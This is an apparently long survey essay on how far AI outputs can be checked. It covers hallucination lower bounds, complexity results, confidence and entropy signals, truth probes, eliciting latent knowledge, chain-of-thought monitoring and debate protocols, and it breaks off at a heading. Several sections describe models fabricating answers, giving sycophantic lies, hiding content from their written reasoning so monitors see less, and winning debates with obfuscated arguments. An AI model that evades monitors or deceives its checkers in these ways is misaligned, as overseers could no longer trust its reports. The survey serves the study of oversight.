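The training method makes the model memorise every training prompt with its answer and return a blank for anything else. There are only finitely many short prompts, so a large enough sample covers all but the rarest of them, and what is known about prompt lengths limits the chance of a long one. If the alphabet has 27 symbols and 99% of prompts are no longer than 20 characters, the bound in the proof requires about 8 × 10^33 examples to keep hallucinations below 2% with 98% confidence.

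Without further assumptions, a better training method can't avoid this explosive growth. Suppose two million prompts are equally likely and their answers follow no pattern. After a million examples, at least half the prompts are still unseen, and the model can only guess at their answers. Suzuki and colleagues prove that for any training method and any fixed amount of data, there is a set of correct answers and a distribution of prompts for which the expected hallucination rate is at least 50%. Real language has regularities that a model can learn, so they don't suggest that real models need this much data. Their theorem convincingly rebuts the claim that diagonal arguments explain practical failures, but it isn't evidence that existing models can reach a low error rate.

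Whether a small probability of error is acceptable depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues compare this probability to the one in data compression, where engineers tolerate a tiny chance of losing information. But at one error per million prompts, a service that answers a billion prompts a day would make 1,000 errors a day.

The guarantee also fails if someone chooses prompts to cause errors. Anyone can defeat the memorising model with a prompt longer than any in its training data. Retraining on such prompts restores the guarantee only if the attacker keeps drawing prompts from the same distribution, and an attacker who studies the new model can switch to different prompts. In the worst-case world Suzuki and colleagues construct, bad prompts always remain, although they may be hard to find. A verifier has the same weakness when a model keeps retrying.

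### Tasks that need more computation than the model performs

A program may be able to do a task in principle but lack the time to finish it. *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) applies this idea to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer produces text one token at a time. For an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, Sikka and Sikka estimate the work at about N² × d operations, so it depends on the input's length, not on the question's difficulty. On their set-up, the model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs 109,243,372,873 operations for any 17-token prompt, whether it asks about renewable energy or an equation.

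They argue that a model can't correctly perform a task that needs more operations than this, and that a second model with the same limit can't check the result. According to their theorem, a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" on a task of size n whose complexity is n³ or higher. The proof cites Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns's time-hierarchy theorem (1965), under which programs with sufficiently more time can solve problems that programs with less time can't.

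The time-hierarchy theorem proves that such problems exist, but it doesn't identify a particular everyday task as one of them. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples, multiplying two n × n matrices, illustrates this. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, but Bill Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that OpenAI reduced the exponent to 2.25 in October 2026. OpenAI later proved that this is optimal for arithmetic circuits. Writing both matrices into the prompt takes at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which exceeds even the schoolbook method's n³.

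Checking a matrix product takes even less computation. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method in 1977 for testing whether A × B = C. The checker picks a column r of random zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C × r. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent tests less than once in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing the product by the schoolbook method. This contradicts Sikka and Sikka's argument that checking generally takes at least as much computation as the task itself.

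Step-by-step reasoning also increases the computation available. The model runs again for each new token and can use everything it has written so far, so the total work grows with the length of the reasoning. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this overcomes the limit, because each run is still limited and a single step may need more work than one run can do. That objection is weak, since any computation can proceed in small steps, as in long multiplication on paper. They also object that models can't write enough tokens for many tasks, which is a real constraint. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves.

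Tools relax that constraint too. A short program can print all the moves for the puzzle, and another can check that each is legal. Sikka and Sikka's main example of a hard verification task is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. They count about 10^17 possible routes, and their example excludes any shortcut. But a standard method from the 1960s, which builds the best long routes out of the best short ones, takes about 400 million steps, which an ordinary computer can run in seconds. A model that writes and runs a program for this method doesn't have to do the calculation itself. Sikka and Sikka accept that systems with several components can do more than a single model, so their argument applies mainly to a model that answers without tools or lengthy reasoning.

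### Solutions that are easy to check

Suppose a harbour has 300 boats and 1,000 rules, each of which lists three conditions and requires at least one of them to hold. One rule might be "boat 4 sails, or boat 9 sails, or boat 17 stays in port". Finding a schedule that satisfies every rule is an example of the logic problem 3-SAT. There are 2^300 possible schedules, or about 2 × 10^90, but if a model proposes one, a checker needs to look up at most 3,000 conditions. The checker is sound and complete for proposed schedules, even if it could never have found a valid one itself.

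The claim that no schedule satisfies the rules is harder to check than the claim that one does. A single valid schedule would refute it, but no known method gives a short proof of every true claim of this kind. Similarly, checking that no shorter route exists takes much more work than checking that a route is under 500 km, which only requires adding up the distances. Asking a model for a solution instead of just a "yes" can therefore make its answer checkable, and letting the checker question the model can allow it to verify more claims.

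NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are equal. 3-SAT, a restricted form of the satisfiability problem, is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Xu and colleagues list satisfiability among the problems on which polynomial-time models must sometimes hallucinate, provided that P and NP differ. That limit applies to a model that has to answer every such question with "yes" or "no", but not to a checker that receives a proposed schedule.

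No calculation alone can confirm someone's birthday. A program that checks ordinary facts like this usually lacks information before it lacks computing power.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many estimates of how long hard problems take rely on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Its strong form, SETH, covers k-SAT, in which each clause has at most k literals. It is the conjecture that no fixed improvement on 2^n steps, such as 2^(0.99n), is possible for every k.

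Both are false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had found a faster algorithm, along with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic then released its own refutation. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm works for any fixed number of conditions per rule. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is

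2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute ETH. SETH is also false because it implies ETH. Bounds that depend on either hypothesis are therefore no longer supported, although some may still be true.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. The hypothesis rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99) for 3-SAT. The new algorithm is consistent with it because the algorithm's exponent eventually exceeds n^0.99.

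The algorithm has no practical effect on checking. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's version just runs an exhaustive search when a formula has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that could fit in a computer's memory. P versus NP remains open, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

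The main limits on verification don't depend on ETH or SETH. The diagonal argument, Rice's theorem and the time-hierarchy theorem need no unproved assumption, and Xu and colleagues' result for satisfiability assumes only P ≠ NP. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects further results on how hard it is to verify neural networks. Checking even simple properties is NP-complete for one common type of network, and for a simplified kind of transformer it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Neither classification relies on ETH. Großmann stresses that these are worst-case results, which don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

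Gumbau Mezquita claims that if P differs from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, then no procedure can check some properties of fixed finite systems in less than exponential time. This claim needs more support, because the assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. Ruling out everything faster than exponential would require a further assumption, similar to the one that has just failed for 3-SAT.

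The new algorithm also does not speed up the exhaustive check of a model with 1,000-bit prompts. To use it, a checker would have to translate the whole network into a formula with a variable for each intermediate result. The exponent in the algorithm's running time would then depend on billions of variables instead of 1,000 bits, so trying every prompt would be faster.

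## What a checker can learn from a model's words and its internal signals

If two situations look the same to a checker but call for different verdicts, it can't be right in both, as in the ferry example, where one day may have been mislabelled. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) apply this idea to a supervisor who reads only a model's text. They conclude that the supervisor can't reliably tell honest answers from plausible fabrications, regardless of the model's size or training.

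### One question in two worlds

Mason and Anand use the example question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In one possible world the study exists, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In another, neither the researcher nor the study exists, and an honest model declines to answer. They count a model as honest, within a margin ε, if it gives the right response in each world with probability at least 1 − ε.

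Their first theorem concerns a model whose response depends only on the question, so it gives each response with the same probability in both worlds. If ε is 10%, being honest in both worlds would require the model to report the conclusion at least 90% of the time and decline at least 90% of the time, which is impossible because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The same contradiction arises for any ε below one half, so no such model is honest in both worlds.

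The arithmetic is right, but the theorem is less about text than the paper suggests, and its proof doesn't involve a supervisor. The model fails because it has no information about which of the two worlds it is in. Its internal signals depend only on its weights and the question, so they are also identical in both worlds, and showing a supervisor more of them would not supply that information.

The theorem also holds the model fixed while the world changes. But a model trained in a world where many articles discuss the study would have different weights from one trained in a world without the study. The theorem therefore applies to facts that did not affect the training data, such as a study that came out after training ended. For those facts, it is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' result about birthdays, which is that a model with no information can only guess or decline to answer.

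The theorem doesn't cover a model that looks the study up, because its response then depends on what the search returns. Mason and Anand remark that the impossibility result still holds with retrieval as long as the supervisor sees only the final text. That remark doesn't fit their definitions, which exclude models that receive documents, and they later give a separate theorem for such models.

### Rewards from a supervisor who can't check

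The second theorem is about a model that receives documents and learns from a supervisor's rewards. The supervisor has limited time to check each answer, say ten minutes. Suppose it would take an hour to find out whether Dr. Yamamoto's study exists. The supervisor then has to give the same fluent answer the same reward whether or not the study exists. Mason and Anand argue that training must therefore push the model towards the same behaviour in both cases, although honesty requires it to answer if the study exists and decline if it doesn't.

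Because the rewards are equal, the model can't learn from this question when to decline, but it could learn that from other questions. Suppose the supervisor can check 1,000 other studies within the budget, and rewards the model for answering only when its documents support the answer. The model may then do the same in the Dr. Yamamoto case. The proof doesn't account for this possibility because it assumes that equal rewards change the model in the same way, even though the model reads different documents in the two worlds. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that rewards can't guarantee honesty on questions the supervisor can't check.

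Even that conclusion depends on how long checking takes. A supervisor who can search a library catalogue in ten minutes will tell the two worlds apart. Mason and Anand also exempt people who prepare training data in advance, because those people can spend as long as they like on each example. This exemption is odd for a theorem about learning, and it means the theorem doesn't cover much of what developers do in practice.

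Mason and Anand add that using several judges in sequence doesn't help if each judge receives only what the previous one passed on, because no later judge can have more information than the first. They acknowledge that this doesn't cover a second judge who sees the original answer, and the proof also assumes that no judge asks the model further questions. They checked parts of their argument by computer, but acknowledge that this doesn't establish whether the definitions describe real systems.

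### Stated confidence and token entropy

A signal that can't settle every case may still be right more often than chance. Researchers usually measure this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC, also written AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss 0.5.

Mason and Anand asked models from four families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) how confident they were in their answers. The AUC of stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models tended to state more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. Because this reversal was consistent, stated confidence is still informative, and a checker that trusted the answers with the lowest stated confidence would have an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72. The paper instead treats the result as a sign that text can't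 carry the information a supervisor needs.

Token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens, did better. Entropy is about 0.08 bits when one of two tokens has a probability of 99%, and about 3.3 bits when ten tokens are equally likely. Mason and Anand tested entropy on 200 questions, half with known answers and half designed to elicit fabrications about such things as invented diseases, nonexistent people or future events. Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.757. On five further models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

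They also estimated how much this helps someone who can check only some of the answers. With no checks, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. Checking the 30% ranked most suspicious by entropy, and replacing any fabrications with a refusal, raised this to 90.2%, which means the checks caught about 60% of the bad responses. Choosing which responses to check by their length gave much of the same benefit, catching about half of the bad responses, compared with 30% for choosing at random.

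Entropy is a misleading signal for citations. Models produced invented references with lower entropy than real ones, because writing something in the format of a reference is easier than recalling the details of an actual one. Practised refusals also have low entropy. Mason and Anand therefore used a separate lookup for citations, which raised the share of acceptable responses to 91.8%.

Other recent work contradicts the finding that stated confidence is backwards. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions from the TriviaQA quiz benchmark to two models from different families. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. These figures could easily shift, because the models made only nine and eight errors. Switching between equivalent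 ways of asking for confidence also changed 4% to 9% of decisions at a cut-off of 0.8. Comparing each answer with three more from the same model worked less well (AUCs of 0.765 and 0.790), partly because a model can repeat the same mistake. In four of the nine errors, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong one.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on much harder questions, 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's stated chances of resolving them were much too high, averaging 62% when it resolved about 10%. They were still useful for ranking the conjectures, because the model tended to give higher chances to the ones it went on to resolve (AUC 0.714).

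Model size and the choice of questions probably explain much of the disagreement. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Many of Mason and Anand's questions are about things that don't exist, whereas every TriviaQA question has an answer. Their result is best read as a warning about small models and trick questions. But it also means a checker can't know in advance whether higher stated confidence makes an answer more or less likely to be right.

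### Calibrated scores that don't separate right from wrong

Some of the more favourable results measure calibration rather than AUC. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the answers given with 60% confidence are right. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that stated confidence was the best calibrated of several signals for automated grading. Its average gap from actual accuracy was about 20 percentage points for smaller models and 14 for larger ones. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A checker could not use that confidence to tell which answers are wrong.

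The Brier score partly reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models, and the best scored 0.103. Several others had reasonable accuracy but scored worse than the benchmark's baseline for calibrated guessing.

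Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show that a model using a weak confidence signal to filter out errors must also withhold many correct answers. They report that confidence signals on realistic factual questions mostly have an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulate a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers too. Out of 1,000 questions, it would go from 750 right and 250 wrong to about 360 right and 19 wrong, with more than 600 left unanswered. At an AUC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95.

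Yona and colleagues write that no method comes close to 0.95 on questions that depend on knowledge. Meyer and colleagues' figures appear to be an exception, but they come from quiz questions, which tend to be about well-known facts, while Yona and colleagues are mainly concerned with obscure ones. Yona and colleagues suggest that a model should give its doubtful answers with an honest statement of doubt instead of withholding them. This keeps the correct answers among them available, but someone else must find out which ones are wrong.

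### Looking for truth without labels

Token probabilities are the last thing a network computes. Before that, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations, which a small classifier called a probe can take as input. If the model represents some statements as true and others as false, a probe might detect the difference even when the model's output is wrong.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train such a probe without telling it which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" It makes two texts from each question, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the activations for both. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No"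 texts, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. The probe assigns a probability of being true to each text, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts it to minimise the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term penalises uncertainty, because otherwise the probe could give 0.5 to everything. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

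The probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall (it went from 82.1% to 83.8%). They hoped that truth is one of very few features that behave consistently under negation, so that a consistent probe would probably have found it.

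Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can fit the objective perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when the number is odd. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms of the objective are zero.

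The result extends to imperfect probes. Replacing each probability p with 1 − p on any set of questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions. With a slightly corrected version of the objective, this leaves the loss unchanged. So for any probe, there is another with the same loss that gives any chosen set of answers.

These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, and a linear probe may be unable to express most of the features. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, in which contrast-consistent search and two other methods that use no labels found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. In one experiment, they showed movie reviews to the model Chinchilla and asked whether each was positive or negative. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave a randomly chosen opinion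 from her. The methods learned to predict Alice's opinion accurately, but failed to predict whether the review was positive. When the prompts instead ended with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Labels would expose Alice, since opinions chosen at random are wrong half the time. They help less if the rival feature is what the labelers believe. The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes this problem. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what will happen there, while people watch through a camera. These people train a "reporter" to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal activity, and they supply the labels themselves, based on what they see.

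The result could be a reporter that translates what the system represents about the vault, or one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe.

| Situation | Reporter that says what is true | Reporter that says what people would believe | Label from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | yes | yes | yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows an empty stand | no | no | no |
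| Diamond stolen, thief has faked the picture | no | yes | yes |

The labels can't distinguish the two reporters in the first two situations. If the third appears in the training data, the mistaken label favours the wrong reporter. More labels of the same sort make no difference, for much the same reason that Mason and Anand's model learned nothing from equal rewards.

This means that training isn't guaranteed to produce the truthful reporter, but it doesn't prove that training can't. Training might produce it, perhaps because reading off an answer is simpler than simulating a person. People can also open the vault in some cases where the picture is faked and correct the labels, so that the two reporters disagree on the training data. A reporter could still learn to give the answer a better-informed person would believe, which would be wrong in cases where nobody can open the vault.

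### Probes trained on labelled statements

By 2026, many researchers were training probes on labelled statements and testing whether they still worked on other kinds of statement. Probes can do very well within a single benchmark. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined probes from every layer of six models and reported an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99 on a benchmark of simple true and false statements. The AUC was only 0.71 to 0.81 on a task much closer to what a fact-checker needs, which was to predict, before a model started writing, whether its answer to a question from the TruthfulQA benchmark would contain an error.

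Early probes often failed outside their training data. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that an earlier probe didn't work on negations of the statements it was trained on. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared another well-known set of probes, which Marks and Tegmark published in 2023, with classifiers that had access only to the wording. When probes trained on statements such as "51 is larger than 30" were tested on statements with "smaller than", the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model was right 7% of the time and the one for the 70-billion-parameter model 55%.

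A score of 7% is so far below chance that the smaller model's probe must have learned something systematic. It probably learned to detect whether the first number is larger, which matches the truth for every "larger than" statement and is the opposite of the truth for every "smaller than" statement. When the training data included both forms, that shortcut no longer worked. Probes for both models then judged statements about the meaning of Spanish words with 97% accuracy, compared with 49% from the wording alone. This is the reporter problem on a small scale, and the remedy was to add training examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

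Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer more widely with the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.3. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics) worked well on the others. But they did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies (AUC of about 0.55). In these lies, the model gave up its original answer after a user who claimed expertise stated a different one. Transfer to these lies was better (AUC of 0.74) in the base version of the model, before it was trained as a chat assistant.

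The same probes scored about 0.55 on a test that separates truth from what the user expects. The prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as a lie because it went against the instruction. Ying and colleagues then trained a probe on all the domains together, and they take its good performance on every domain as evidence of a general truth direction. The result is less reassuring for fact-checking, because a probe that accepts true statements in ordinary contexts but flags them when the user expects falsehoods can't be tracking truth alone. It may be closer to the reporter that outputs what people would believe.

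A probe can also learn about the form of an answer from its training labels. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe can score well by measuring length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) remove this shortcut by adding the word "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to recognise whether the added word is correct. They balance the examples so that the length or style of an answer doesn't help.

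They trained these probes only on TriviaQA, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The probes' AUC was 0.69 to 0.76 on new TriviaQA questions, 0.68 to 0.74 on a second benchmark and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which asks about obscure people and things. For the model Gemma-2-2b, an ordinary probe scored slightly higher on TriviaQA (0.77 against 0.76) but much lower on the other two benchmarks (0.65 against 0.74, and 0.54 against 0.65). At least part of the signal therefore carries over to new questions. It is still too weak to act as a filter, since Yona and colleagues' simulated model had an AUC of 0.71 and lost half its correct answers.

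Researchers know much better than they did in 2022 how to train a probe that transfers, and they no longer expect consistency alone to identify the truth. The best remedy so far is varied training data, including cases where truth differs from the other properties a probe might detect instead. Someone has to know the right answers in those cases. Even an ideal probe would approve a falsehood that the model had learned as a fact, because it only examines the model's internal signals.

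### Visible reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Nothing guarantees that the written steps are the ones the model took to reach its answer, so the theorems about reasoning traces may not apply.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended reading a model's chain of thought for signs that it intends to misbehave. The paper warned that this monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to use it might not last. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has since tracked how well such monitoring works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how far people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

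In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that monitorability is declining, and that several of the properties it depends on are weakening in tests of models before their release. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

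One of these trends is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests could only do this with problems that would take at most about six minutes. A short chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model did little reasoning. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when explicitly told to, but they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

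Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found this when the reward didn't match what the developers wanted. It also lists concerns from other research, including training against a monitor and accidentally letting the chain of thought influence the grade. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. One condition is that the monitor recognises harmful behaviour when the evidence is there. A weak monitor can fail to do this even if the reasoning is accurate.

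A model's written reasons may not show how it reached its answer, and how much this matters for checking truth depends on the kind of answer. A verifier that confirms every step of a proof establishes that the theorem is true, even if the model guessed the theorem and wrote the proof afterwards. But the reasons a model gives for changing a patient's medicine may all be correct without settling whether the change is right, so a doctor also has to judge whether the model weighed them properly. If the model recommended the change because the patient asked for it, and then listed medical reasons that fit, the doctor would be trusting a judgement that the model never made.

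## Proofs about questioning: debate and interactive proofs

A checker that can't judge a model's answer by reading it may still be able to test it by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind harbour master has two flags of the same size and shape, and a model with a camera claims that their colours differ. The harbour master numbers the flags on the back and shows the model which is which. The harbour master then tosses a coin out of the camera's view to choose a flag, shows the camera the front of that flag and asks for its number. The model can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and its chance of getting 20 answers right in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the harbour master can accept the claim.

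*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, defines an interactive proof as an exchange of messages between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier that runs in polynomial time. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

### Turning rules into arithmetic

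It is harder to check the claim that no schedule for the harbour's 300 boats satisfies all 1,000 rules. Such claims may have no short proof, but in 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check them by asking questions.

For example, suppose there are two boats and the only rule is that at least one must sail. Let x be 1 if the first boat sails and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the same for the second boat. The expression x + y − xy is 1 for every schedule that satisfies the rule and 0 for the one that doesn't. Adding it up over all four schedules gives the number of valid schedules, which is 3.

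Suppose a model claims that the total of x + y − xy over x and y is 0, where each variable can be 0 or 1. The checker asks it to add up over y only and give the result as a formula in x. The correct formula is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. The model must give a formula whose values add up to 0, so it gives a wrong one, such as 2x − 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks x at random from a large range, the two formulas will almost certainly disagree there. At x = 17, the model's formula gives 33 and the correct one gives 18. The model must now defend the claim that the total over y is 33 when x = 17, which is also false but has one variable fewer to add up over. After a similar question about y, no such variables remain, and the checker can calculate x + y − xy for the chosen numbers and find the error.

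With 300 boats this takes 300 rounds, although there are 2^300 schedules. In 1992 Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem that a program can solve with polynomial memory (PSPACE). Interactive proofs can't work for problems outside that class, so the result is usually written IP = PSPACE.

The method has two drawbacks for checking AI systems. The honest prover may have to add up all 2^300 schedules, which no real model can do. The checker also has to evaluate the rules at values that correspond to no schedule, such as x = 17. This is easy when the rules are a written formula, but there is no formula if a schedule counts as valid when an experienced harbour master approves of it. The harbour master can only judge schedules in which each boat either sails or stays in port, so they cannot evaluate the rules at x = 17.

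Complexity theorists model such a judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. A result relativises if it holds for every oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE does not relativise, but they add that efficient checking is still possible if two provers compete.

### Debate before a weak judge

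*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum debate between two models, Alice and Bob. Each model answers the same question, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information.

One of their examples is counting primes. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims that there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven. She says four in 1–8, which is correct, and three in 9–16, which is one too many. Bob points to 9–16, and she claims two primes in 9–12 and one in 13–16. Bob points to 9–12, and she claims one prime in 9–10 and one in 11–12. Bob points to 9–10, and Alice has to say which of the two numbers is prime. She picks 9. The judge checks that 9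 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

The judge only had to add small numbers and test one number for primality. Doubling the range adds one round, so a false count of the primes up to 2^40 would fail after 40 rounds. If Alice's original count had been right, Bob could not have pointed to a false half.

Irving and colleagues describe how each extra turn in a debate lets the judge decide more questions. A judge working alone can answer questions in P. If Alice may offer a solution for the judge to check, the judge can also answer questions in NP. If Bob may reply, the judge can settle claims of the form "there is an x such that no y refutes it", and each further turn adds another quantifier. With a polynomial number of turns, debate covers all of PSPACE. Interactive proofs cover the same class, but the debate result relativises, so the judge's verdicts can come from a black box.

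The theorem assumes that both models play perfectly. For real debates, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show where it holds. They also worry that people judging a debate tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and that a dispute about an advanced proof may end in a step full of terms the judge doesn't know. Some questions depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together, but a debate follows a single line of argument.

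### Debaters with limited computing power

Perfect play can be far beyond any real model, because an honest debater in the 2018 theorem may have to simulate an exponentially long computation to know which half of it contains the lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed "doubly-efficient" debates, in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

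Their example is a model that drafts a long legal contract. Whether each passage is acceptable depends on human judgement, but no expert can read every draft the model produces in training. In their protocols, one model writes out the reasoning behind its work and the other looks for a mistake, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is. For a computation with T steps and S units of memory, the honest debaters' work is proportional to T log T and the verifier's work is proportional to S log T. The results also cover judgements that vary at random, as when two experts disagree about a clause. The honest side then only has to win more often than not, because repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rare.

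Human judgements are needed only during training. After that, people would trust the first model's output unless the second pointed out a flaw, so the safeguard depends on how well the second model has learned to find flaws.

The protocols require the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, given enough time. Many good judgements don't come in that form. An experienced engineer may be sure that a design will fail without being able to list every step of the reasoning. Debates in which Alice only splits a claim into smaller claims, as she did with the primes, don't require the whole argument to be written out, but they have a different weakness.

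### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose Alice claims in a debate with Bob that a number with about 600 digits is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice says that no factor lies in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these statements is false, but Bob can't tell which, so he has to guess, and guess again each time Alice splits the range. After about 1,000 rounds, the debate almost certainly ends at a number that isn't a factor. The judge confirms that Alice's last statement is true, and Bob loses even though he was right.

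Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with debates. An argument is obfuscated if both sides can know that it contains a flaw but neither can find it. In this case Bob could show the judge the result of the test, but a debate about a medical trial or a large program may offer no such shortcut.

Obfuscation undermines the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Alice can win without being more skilled than Bob, because she can easily divide an argument into parts, and finding the flawed part may be practically impossible. The judge can't solve the problem by ruling against every argument in which Bob can't find a flaw, since many of those arguments are correct.

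### Prover-estimator debate

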